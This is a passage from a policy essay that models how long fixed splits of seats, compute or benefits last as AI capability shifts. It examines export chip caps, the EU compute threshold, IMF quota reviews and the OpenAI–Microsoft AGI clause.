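Task length has a natural doubling time, unlike index points. The evaluation group METR measures how long tasks take a skilled human and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months on the most recent data alone. Over two years, the first rate gives an 11-fold increase and the second a 64-fold increase. More testing may not soon settle which rate is right, because the strongest models have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.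 For hacking tasks, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, but it predates the large jumps of April 2026, so the doubling time is probably shorter now.

Training compute has grown quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its largest estimate is 5 × 10²⁶, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, and it has no estimates for the leading American models released since GPT-5.

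Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, slightly higher than GPT-4, although it was trained with about a ninth of the compute. Gemma came out two years after GPT-4, so efficiency rose about threefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found a similar rate for 2012 to 2023, with the compute required halving about every eight months. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, a developer that gets both gains can train as if it had 12 times the compute of the year before.

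These two sources of growth affect relative position differently. Better methods spread when researchers publish them, change jobs or distil a rival's model, so a follower eventually gets most of the benefit. Chips don't spread this way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance that could be identified and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of the total, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers and are now well over a year old, so the shares are rough.

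A much larger supply of compute has not produced a proportionate lead. xAI's Grok 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released within a month of each other in early 2025, scored 138.7 and 139.3 in Epoch's table, although Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute to train. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers, which shifts some of the compute from training to use, but that can hardly account for a factor of 90. GPT-5 also scored higher than Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the compute. The balance of compute can therefore differ from the balance of capability. Either could count as the underlying balance, and a formula that matched one could be badly wrong about the other.

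A party's access to compute can also change much faster than the amount it owns. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies had long rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that after the United States tightened its rules, those data centres had more capacity than they could rent out. The tighter rules have reportedly led Z.ai to postpone releases. Chinese-made chips are not yet a full substitute. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

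### Why a lead is not the same as power

There is no established way to convert an ECI score into p, a party's chance of winning a fight in the bargaining model. A government's bargaining power also depends on its army, economy and allies, and a developer's also depends on its money, its chips and how easily its customers can leave.

Even within one narrow field, the importance of a capability gap can depend on what the user needs the model to do. The British and American institutes asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent because the test gives credit for partial progress, but it never ran its own code on the target, the step that lets an attacker take over. The strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average, so the gap would be decisive for an attacker who needed that step.

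The network attack results suggest the opposite. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. An attacker with time to keep trying might accept the lower success rate, especially because open-weight models are cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and on a real network the early failures might expose the attacker.

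Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of capability. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many developers buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, which can narrow the measured gap more than the real one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models from different years on a single set of benchmarks.

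Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true gap may be wider than the measured one. Chinese developers have begun to do something similar. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A developer that pauses training or release will slip down the rankings, but it still has its staff, chips and money, so its bargaining position may hardly change.

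## How long a fixed split of seats, compute or benefits would last

A fixed formula lasts until relative strength has shifted so far that one party would do better by fighting. How long that takes depends on how large a shift is needed and how fast the balance is moving. Nobody can yet convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning, so any estimate has to assume a relationship between them. The simplest assumption is that a party's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, so a party twice as strong as its rival would win two fights in three.

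### From a range to a date

Take an equal split and a fight that would destroy a fifth of what the parties are dividing. The tolerable range ends when one party has 62.5 per cent of the total strength and the other 37.5 per cent, which makes the first 1.67 times as strong as the second. For any equal split, the limiting ratio R is

R = 1/(1 − 2d)

If the parties start out equal and one gains on the other by a fraction g each year, the lifetime in years is

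ln R / ln(1 + g)

If relative strength grows by 1 per cent a year, a little slower than the change in Lebanon, the split lasts 51 years. If it doubles every year, the split lasts about nine months.

One measured rate falls between these two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI was therefore gaining about a third a year on a party that only kept pace with the total. The table gives lifetimes at all three rates:

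| Fraction a fight would destroy (d) | Limiting ratio | 1% a year | 33% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 11 years | 4 months | under 2 months |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 22 years | 9 months | 4 months |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 51 years | 21 months | 9 months |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 92 years | 3.2 years | 16 months |
| 0.4 | 5 | 162 years | 5.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | none | no limit | no limit | no limit |

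These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Lebanon allows a rough check. Muslims held 25 of the 55 seats, so with d at 0.2 they would have gained by fighting once they outnumbered Christians by 1.32 to one. If the ratio of Muslims to Christians grew by 1.4 per cent a year from its 1932 level, it would have reached that point in about 1954 counting only residents, 1961 counting recent emigrants as well, and 1978 counting all emigrants. The crisis of 1958 and the war of 1975 both fall within this 24-year span, but the span is so wide, and the value of d so uncertain, that they support the model only weakly.

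The lifetimes in the table depend heavily on how strength affects the chance of winning. If that chance depended on the square of a party's strength, a party twice as strong would win four fights in five, and every lifetime would halve. If it depended on the square root, the lifetimes would double.

The assumption that relative strength doubles every year is also severe. If capability doubles every four months, the follower's lag would have to grow by four months a year. If the lag grows by two months a year, an equal split lasts about 18 months at d = 0.2, or 31 months if capability doubles every seven months. The published lags show no clear trend, so even these estimates may be too short.

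Foresight can shorten how long a fixed split lasts, because without an enforcer the declining party may attack before the limit is reached. The figures in the table are then closer to a maximum than an average.

### A constant lag in a faster field

A split can become outdated even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. With a constant lag of four months, the leader is 1.49 times as strong as the follower when capability doubles every seven months, and twice as strong when it doubles every four. Only the second ratio exceeds the limit of 1.67, so an equal split that both parties would tolerate at the slower pace gives the leader a reason to fight at the faster one.

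With d at 0.2, an equal split fits a lag of up to about 74 per cent of the doubling time, which is 5.2 months in the slower case and 2.9 months in the faster. The two sides could easily disagree about whether anything had changed, because the follower would still be four months behind, as it was at signing, while the leader's advantage on any given day would be much larger.

Which capability they measured would also matter, because the same two parties could be within the tolerable range in general capability but outside it in hacking. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by four months in general capability but by six to seven months in hacking. With AISI's doubling time of eight months for hacking, the six-to-seven-month lag gives a ratio of 1.7 to 1.8, just past the limit.

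### Seats and votes

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 seats, and its members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two nominees each from the United States and Germany.

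Two seats are 5 per cent of the panel, while the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues could identify. The seats were never meant to match national strength. The United Nations describes a membership that reflects gender, geography and different levels of technological development. The members are individual experts who write reports and briefs but do not allocate anything, so a powerful country loses little by being underrepresented.

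A body with binding powers would be under more strain. With d at 0.2, an equal split would last a three-year term only if neither party gained on the other by more than about 19 per cent a year. Over five years, the limit is about 11 per cent a year.

The most detailed design for such a body is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The plan borrows heavily from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and distributes votes in proportion to equity:

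| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding countries together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Countries only |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), need two thirds of the votes. According to the proposal's summary, they also need the consent of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits this requirement.

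With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States already gets its way on every ordinary question, and raising its share to 60 per cent would give it nothing more. Any American grievance would therefore concern the major decisions. If votes were like shares of revenue, the American quota would be in trouble on the first day. With d at 0.2, the United States would do better alone once its share of total strength passed 65 per cent, and its share of compute is already higher. It would stay only if it lost at least 31 per cent of what the project was worth by leaving.

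The two-thirds threshold creates another problem, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote with it. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and the project counted only the remaining equity in votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two thirds. The other countries would then lose their power to block major decisions by vote, although the American share of equity had not changed, and only the founders' separate consent would still protect them.

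Forethought's design reduces one cause of mismatch. Members agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, so they would share most gains in capability. Their relative strength would then depend mainly on who controlled the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

### Chip caps

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which set fixed limits on compute for most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three levels of access. Eighteen allies could buy without limit, and countries of concern such as China remained shut out of the most advanced chips. Every other country could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count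 toward these caps.

The legal cap was set in processing power, so it covered fewer chips as chips improved. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts it at 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country, which could be used at any time between 2025 and 2027. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calculates that 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips equal about 22,000 of the newer B200, 13,200 of the GB300 and perhaps 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027.

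This makes the caps more restrictive, as CSIS says, but only in relative terms. The smaller number of chips does the same work, and better training methods get more out of it each year, but the country's share of the world total shrinks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If that was roughly the total at the end of 2025, after the stock had tripled in a year, a full national allotment fell over that year from about 1 per cent of the world's AI compute to a third of 1 per cent. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate the allotment would be about 0.05 per cent of the total by the end of 2027. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, forty times one country's three-year cap.

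The rule also contained percentages, which held up better because they scaled with a company's compute. American companies in its trusted-user scheme had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country. A company with a million chips could put 70,000 in Malaysia, or 700,000 if it grew to ten million.

Approved companies from the capped countries had a third arrangement, a schedule of rising amounts. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* shows the allowance for each company in each country growing eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and 2027. That is far better than a fixed amount, but on the projection above, the world stock would grow about twentyfold over the same three years. Whoever writes such a schedule has to forecast the industry's growth and will probably get it wrong.

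The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, declined to set allocations for later years because the AI industry, security needs and geopolitics were all changing, as it explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. An annual review would have set those allocations, according to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

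The new administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply and before any review had taken place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected to the burden on American companies and to the downgrading of dozens of countries to "second-tier status", but did not mention outdated numbers. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the department later ruled out reinstating the rule.

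The caps therefore show how an absolute allotment would become outdated in theory, but not how countries would have reacted to it. CSIS expected some countries to build modest AI industries independent of both Washington and Beijing, and to rely more on open-weight models. That guess was reasonable, but nobody has been able to test it. The rule also differed from a power-sharing agreement because one government imposed it. It lasted four months because the presidency changed hands, a factor the lifetime formula doesn't include.

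A later American rule shows that percentages can go out of date too. Since January 2026 a company may sell China certain older chips, mainly Nvidia's H200, up to half the number of the same model it has sold in the United States. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates the limit at 900,000 chips, about two years of Chinese production, and expects it to rise by 150,000 a quarter at first. It would then level off as American customers moved to newer chips. China could still buy half as many H200s as the United States had bought, but they would give it a shrinking share of the compute that mattered.

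### The EU compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed number to divide obligations instead of resources. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer then has additional duties. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the threshold and training Grok 4 about 50 times the threshold.

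As training runs grow, more developers cross a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will be above it by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model would instead cover about 15 new models a year. This median forecast stays roughly constant, though the uncertainty around it is wide.

The threshold also becomes outdated because newer models can match older ones with less training compute. Gemma 3 27B slightly outscores GPT-4 but took only about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore covers models that are now far behind the leaders and misses some that are as capable as those it was written for. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the outdated models, but it would also miss more of the capable ones.

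Under Article 51 of the Act, the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In October 2025 the Commission's research service published a study of compute thresholds, one of six reports in *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (European Commission, 2025).

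But in April 2026, when tens of models were about to cross the threshold, the Commission still had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in early September. Unlike Lebanon's reformers, the Commission has both a procedure for making the change and the authority to use it, but these evidently do not guarantee that it will act. There is a reasonable argument for delay, since companies want to know which rules will apply to a model before they spend a year building it.

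Forethought's plan sets a similar limit, requiring members to get permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project, though the project could change that threshold. If training compute has kept growing fourfold a year since Grok 4, the largest runs reached the threshold in about January 2026, the month the plan appeared. Two years later, at the same growth rate, the largest runs would be 16 times the threshold.

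### Benefits: sums, percentages and windfalls

Proposals to share the benefits of AI often have a strategic purpose as well as a charitable one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the idea that offering AI resources could persuade countries that have no leading AI developers to join a safety treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint research project that would divide its proceeds "equitably" among its members, which could mean equal shares for each country, shares by population or shares by need. Forethought reserves 10 per cent of equity for countries in good standing, and divides half of that equally among them and the other half by population.

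Payments under the Windfall Clause grow faster than profit, unlike a fixed sum or a fixed percentage. Under the proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2019), AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, of a kind that only an economically transformative breakthrough could bring. *The Windfall Clause* leaves room for many schedules. In this invented comparison the company pays nothing on its first $100 billion of yearly profit and 20 per cent of the rest:

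| Yearly profit | Fixed sum of $1 billion | Fixed 10 per cent | Windfall schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion (10%) | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion (1%) | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion (0.1%) | $100 billion | $180 billion (18%) |

The windfall schedule suits a company that does not expect to become so rich, because signing costs it almost nothing at the time. Its payments to the public would also be largest when AI has changed the economy most. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents it as a middle way for cases where taxes might not reach a dominant company's profits, and notes that companies would adopt it voluntarily.

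The weakness of a windfall clause is the commitment problem. A company that earns a trillion dollars a year is far stronger than it was when it signed, and it must hand over a larger fraction of its earnings just when it is best able to refuse. Unlike quotas such as Lebanon's, which keep a rising party's share fixed, a windfall clause reduces that share as the party grows stronger.

In the bargaining model, even a party that is certain to win keeps only 1 − d after a fight, so it gains nothing by seizing a share no larger than d. A company will pay the 18 per cent as long as breaking its promise would cost it at least 18 per cent of its profit, through lawsuits, lost customers or government retaliation. A flat 10 per cent would need a penalty just over half as large. Forethought's 10 per cent for outside countries could survive any shift in power if d stayed above 0.1. Designers who want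 a benefit share to last could therefore set it below what a party would probably lose by breaking the agreement.

### Where conflict is very costly

These lifetimes may all be too short, because the parties might put up with almost anything to avoid a fight. This is partly true in the model, where an equal split has no time limit once d reaches a half. A fight over AI between the United States and China could be as damaging as one over the Security Council's permanent seats, and then a large mismatch might last for decades.

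However, a party can usually escape an agreement with less loss to itself than war would bring. A government can stop paying, ignore a ruling or leave, and a company can move its work elsewhere. The rising party is limited by its own loss from whichever option harms it least, however badly the others would suffer. If the leader would lose only a twentieth of what the arrangement is worth by leaving, the first row of the lifetime table applies to it, even if leaving ruined everyone else. The most capable parties are also likely to find leaving easiest, since they need the shared resource least.

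The parties may therefore have to design the agreement so that conflict would do them serious damage. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries kill switches for the project's data centres. It also proposes encrypting and dividing the models so that, where technically feasible, nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders cooperated. If the United States tried to keep the project for itself after AGI arrived, its partners could shut down the machines, including those on American soil. The switches would make a fight more damaging, while dividing the models would reduce the chance of winning it. Both measures would have to work against the country that hosts half the hardware, and nobody has yet tried to build them at that scale.

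## Renegotiation clauses

A renegotiation clause reopens the shares at a set date or after a set event, so that the parties can adjust them before any party would rather fight than accept them. Lebanon never had one that worked, because neither Article 95 of its constitution nor the Taif Agreement set a date for ending the "temporary" shares.

### What a clause has to settle

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for renegotiation, because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But the balance of power may shift long before then, and both sides have time to prepare for a confrontation.

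A clause triggered by an event can follow the underlying balance more closely, if both parties can recognise the event and neither controls it. Lebanon's six-to-five ratio was supposed to last until the next census, but the census needed a government order, and the government never gave one. A clause can also let any party ask for a review. This helps with changes that nobody foresaw, though a strong party could ask every year and a reluctant one could refuse to discuss anything.

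The consent rule determines who can stop a revision. If every party must agree, any party that stands to lose can veto the revision. If a simple majority is enough, the shares don't protect any party that lacks a majority of its own. Most agreements set a threshold in between, such as two thirds, or leave the decision to an arbitrator.

The parties also need a time limit for the talks and a default outcome that applies if the talks end without agreement. The default influences the result even when the talks succeed, because each side compares every offer with what it would get by refusing. Drafters can easily neglect the default because everyone hopes never to use it.

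### Who gains from delay

Suppose Hill and Coast, the two provinces with a shared port, agreed to split its revenue equally when they were equally strong. Coast's chance of winning a fight has since risen to 0.6, and a fight would still destroy a fifth of the revenue. They now renegotiate, and each gets what it would expect to get from a fight plus half of the revenue saved by avoiding one.

| Default outcome | Coast's return without a deal | Hill's return without a deal | Shares they agree on (Coast, Hill) |
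|---|---|---|---|
| The existing shares continue | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| The agreement lapses and they fight | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| An arbitrator divides the revenue by strength | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 |

Strength and costs are the same in every row. If the existing shares continue, Hill has no reason to concede and can let the talks drag on. Coast could threaten to fight, but fighting is worth only 0.48 to it, so Hill can ignore the threat. If the agreement lapses, Hill is in a hurry because Coast is still growing and will be able to ask for more next year.

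Continuing the existing shares delays change and then makes it abrupt. Once Coast's chance of winning passes 0.625, it would rather fight than keep half, and dividing the savings from not fighting equally would then raise its share from 0.50 to 0.60 in one step. Hill might concede less if it could make a final offer. Either way, Coast would gain by threatening force after years of talks had changed nothing.

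### Clauses that expire and clauses that continue

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains the limited duration of some agreements as a response to uncertainty. States that cannot predict how the gains from an agreement will be divided sign for a limited period, see how it works out and then renegotiate. They benefit more from this when they are more uncertain, but each round of talks takes time and resources, and if the results are hard to interpret they need a longer first period to learn anything. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she tested the argument on a random sample of agreements from the United Nations' treaty series and found that those made under greater uncertainty were more likely to have a limited duration.

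Koremenos's best-known case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the other members. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent. Italy and West Germany wanted a limited term because they were unsure how much forgoing nuclear weapons would harm them. They compromised on 25 years from 1970, after which a majority of the members would decide how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Her data cover how states design agreements, not how often renegotiation succeeds. Learning how an arrangement works is also easier than agreeing on new shares when one side knows it will lose.

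South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 provided for a power-sharing government of national unity that would last until 1999 at the latest. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportional share of the cabinet, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The two houses of parliament, sitting together, had two years to adopt a permanent constitution by a two-thirds majority.

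The drafters specified what would happen if the members could not agree on a text. A panel of experts would first try to break the deadlock. After that, a simple majority could put its own text to a referendum, where it would need 60 per cent. The African National Congress (ANC) held 312 of the 490 seats, 15 short of two thirds, but it had just won almost 63 per cent of the national vote. The ANC could reasonably expect to win a referendum, so its opponents had little to gain from holding out. The members adopted a text in May 1996, just before the deadline, and it gave parties no permanent right to a share of the cabinet. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, left the government within weeks.

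The minority parties accepted these terms partly because the clause did not reopen everything. Before the first election, the negotiators had agreed on 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect, with a new Constitutional Court to check that it did. The court rejected the first text in September 1996 and approved a revised one in December. The principles it enforced covered rights and the structure of the state after the guarantee of offices had ended. South Africa is less helpful as a model for shifting power, since the ANC's majority was already clear when the period began.

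Burundi also chose to review its ethnic quotas, but with a less clear default. Its 2005 constitution, which followed a long civil war, gave Hutu 60 per cent and Tutsi 40 per cent of the seats in the National Assembly, and each group half the seats in the Senate. Estimates usually put Tutsi at about 14 per cent of the population. A new constitution in 2018 gave the Senate five years to evaluate the quotas and decide whether to end or extend them, but did not specify what would happen if it did neither.

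The five years ran out in June 2023, and the Senate began its public consultations only that summer. The quotas still applied to the parliament elected in June 2025. The shares therefore continued by default, which protects the Tutsi quota for now but leaves it dependent on an overdue decision. The equal split in the Senate may offer less protection than it appears to, because the ruling party dominates the chamber and its Tutsi members owe their seats to the party. Picard makes a similar point about Lebanon's Christian deputies.

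### The IMF's quota reviews

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has the longest experience of scheduled review. It lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and each member has a quota that determines how much it pays in, most of its votes and how much it can normally borrow. The IMF's Articles of Agreement require a general review of quotas at least every five years, as the IMF (2026) restated in a committee document in April.

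New quotas at the International Monetary Fund need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with 16.5 per cent, can block them alone. *Прагът от 15 процента*, an article on the Bulgarian opinion site Pogled.info, argues that the United States would lose this veto if quotas followed economic weight. Adjusted for price differences, the American share of world output fell to 14.83 per cent in 2025, while China's reached 19.61 per cent. But the American share is about a quarter at market exchange rates, so the argument depends on how one measures an economy.

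The veto makes a small change in shares unusually important. If the United States went from 16.5 to 14.9 per cent, it would lose its veto along with about a tenth of its votes. Like the mountain pass in the bargaining models, the veto gives Washington a reason to resist even gradual revision.

The longest delay held up a reform that left the American veto intact. In December 2010 the members completed the fourteenth review, which doubled total quotas and moved about six percentage points of quota share towards emerging economies. The new quotas could not take effect until an amendment reforming the Executive Board entered into force. The amendment needed American ratification, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

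The fifteenth review missed its deadline of 15 December 2015, before the results of the previous review had taken effect. The *Report of the Executive Board to the Board of Governors on Progress* records that in February 2016 the governors welcomed the amendment and regretted the missed deadline. The fifteenth review ended in 2020 with no quota increase.

In the sixteenth review, the governors avoided the question of relative shares. They approved a 50 per cent quota increase for every member in December 2023, according to the IMF. Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* notes that an equal percentage increase should barely move relative voting power. Context.ph reports that many members would have supported a realignment too. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* presents the unchanged shares to an American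 audience as an advantage, because the United States keeps its veto.

Even this increase has been slow. The United States had not ratified it by April 2026 (Bretton Woods Project, 2026). The Treasury secretary was nevertheless calling for a strong, quota-based IMF, and the IMF's managing director expected Congress to agree to the increase (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*). In May the IMF gave members another six months to consent, until 15 November 2026. The same decision extended the period for the fourteenth review, so the IMF was still waiting for consents to increases it had agreed in 2010.

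The members postponed the harder question of realigning quota shares to the seventeenth review, which is due by December 2028 under the five-year rule. They had asked the Executive Board to develop approaches to realignment, including a new quota formula, by June 2025. The Board has produced a set of principles to guide future discussions, and the IMF acknowledges that members disagree about whether the present formula, from 2008, still meets its aims. Pogled.info reports that the governor of China's central bank called for firm deadlines at the annual meetings in October 2026. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques examine a more practical way forward, which includes compensating the countries that would lose quota share.

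Reviewing the quotas every five years has therefore not kept members' shares close to their economic weight. If talks fail, the existing quotas continue, and one of the members that benefits from this can make the talks fail. Countries do not go to war over IMF quotas, but rising members do have alternatives. China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016, the same month the 2010 reform took effect. The wait for a larger voice in the old institutions was probably one of China's several reasons for wanting its own bank.

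### OpenAI, Microsoft and the arrival of AGI

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is the clearest AI example of an event trigger. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but the contract excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from those rights. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI from a copy that became public as a court exhibit: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's board would decide when such a system existed. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the exclusion was meant to prevent one profit-driven company from having sole control of a technology that might change the world.

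This trigger was hard to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes it as neither concrete nor easily observable, and questions how anyone could measure economically valuable work before a system was in use. The party that would gain from the trigger also had the right to decide whether it had been met. By 2025 the two chief executives disagreed in line with their interests. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that AGI was within sight, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such claims as hype and proposed 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy as the real test.

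OpenAI and Microsoft had already tried to make the test for AGI more exact. In 2023 they added a category of "sufficient AGI", meaning a system able to generate the maximum profits to which OpenAI's early investors were entitled. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a figure of about $100 billion. The system did not have to earn the money first, so someone would have had to forecast its profits using a method Microsoft approved. The profit figure replaced a vague definition but did not make the arrival of AGI any easier to observe.

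A renegotiation became necessary because OpenAI wanted to restructure as a more conventional company and needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft withheld consent, hoping to remove the AGI clause and extend its rights past 2030. The Decoder reported that if the talks stalled, Microsoft would keep its rights to revenue and future profits, while OpenAI would lose its chance of a stock market listing. According to Tom's Hardware, $10 billion of investment from SoftBank also depended on an agreement by the end of the year. A person close to the talks called the AGI clause "a negotiating chit", a threat OpenAI could make but could hardly risk carrying out.

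They settled in October 2025 and revised the terms again in April 2026:

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, with confirmation by an independent panel | No longer relevant |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2030, or until AGI | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
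| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20 per cent of revenue | Until the panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, at the same rate, up to a cap |

The October terms, as OpenAI (2025) described them, moved the final decision on whether AGI had been reached from OpenAI to the panel. Less depended on that decision than before, because Microsoft would keep its access to models after AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. But the panel would still have had to apply the old definition, and a finding that AGI had been reached would have ended the payments.

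Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the trigger altogether. The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's announcement (2026). OpenAI also became free to sell its products through any cloud provider, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes someone familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft had reportedly been weighing legal action over a possible breach of contract, and The Irish Times expected the new terms to let OpenAI proceed with a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon.

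A little over four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler. Under the October terms, his remark about reaching AGI could have started a dispute over a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

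SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April revision as at least the third since the start of 2025. So two companies can renegotiate quickly enough to keep up with AI, at least when each needs something from the other and a court would enforce the old contract in the meantime. OpenAI and Microsoft did so without using the trigger they had written. The new terms are largely fixed and run to 2030 and 2032, but the companies may well reopen them too, given how briefly the earlier versions lasted.

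### When the talks outlast the formula

A review helps only if it finishes while both parties still prefer the existing shares to a fight. If one side gains 1 per cent a year on the other, an equal split lasts for decades, and a review on the IMF's schedule, with a five-year interval and then five years of waiting, would be fast enough. If one side gains a third each year, the split lasts 21 months, and a two-year negotiation like South Africa's would be too slow. If relative strength doubles every year, the split lasts nine months, so talks that take six months would have to begin within three months of signing.

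Frequent reviews are also risky, because each gives the parties another occasion to make threats. In 2025 Microsoft threatened to stall and OpenAI was rumoured to be considering a competition complaint. Such threats are fairly safe for companies but not for communities with militias. If each review had a 3 per cent chance of breaking down, the chance of at least one breakdown in ten reviews would be 26 per cent, so a single large revision with a 20 per cent risk would be safer.

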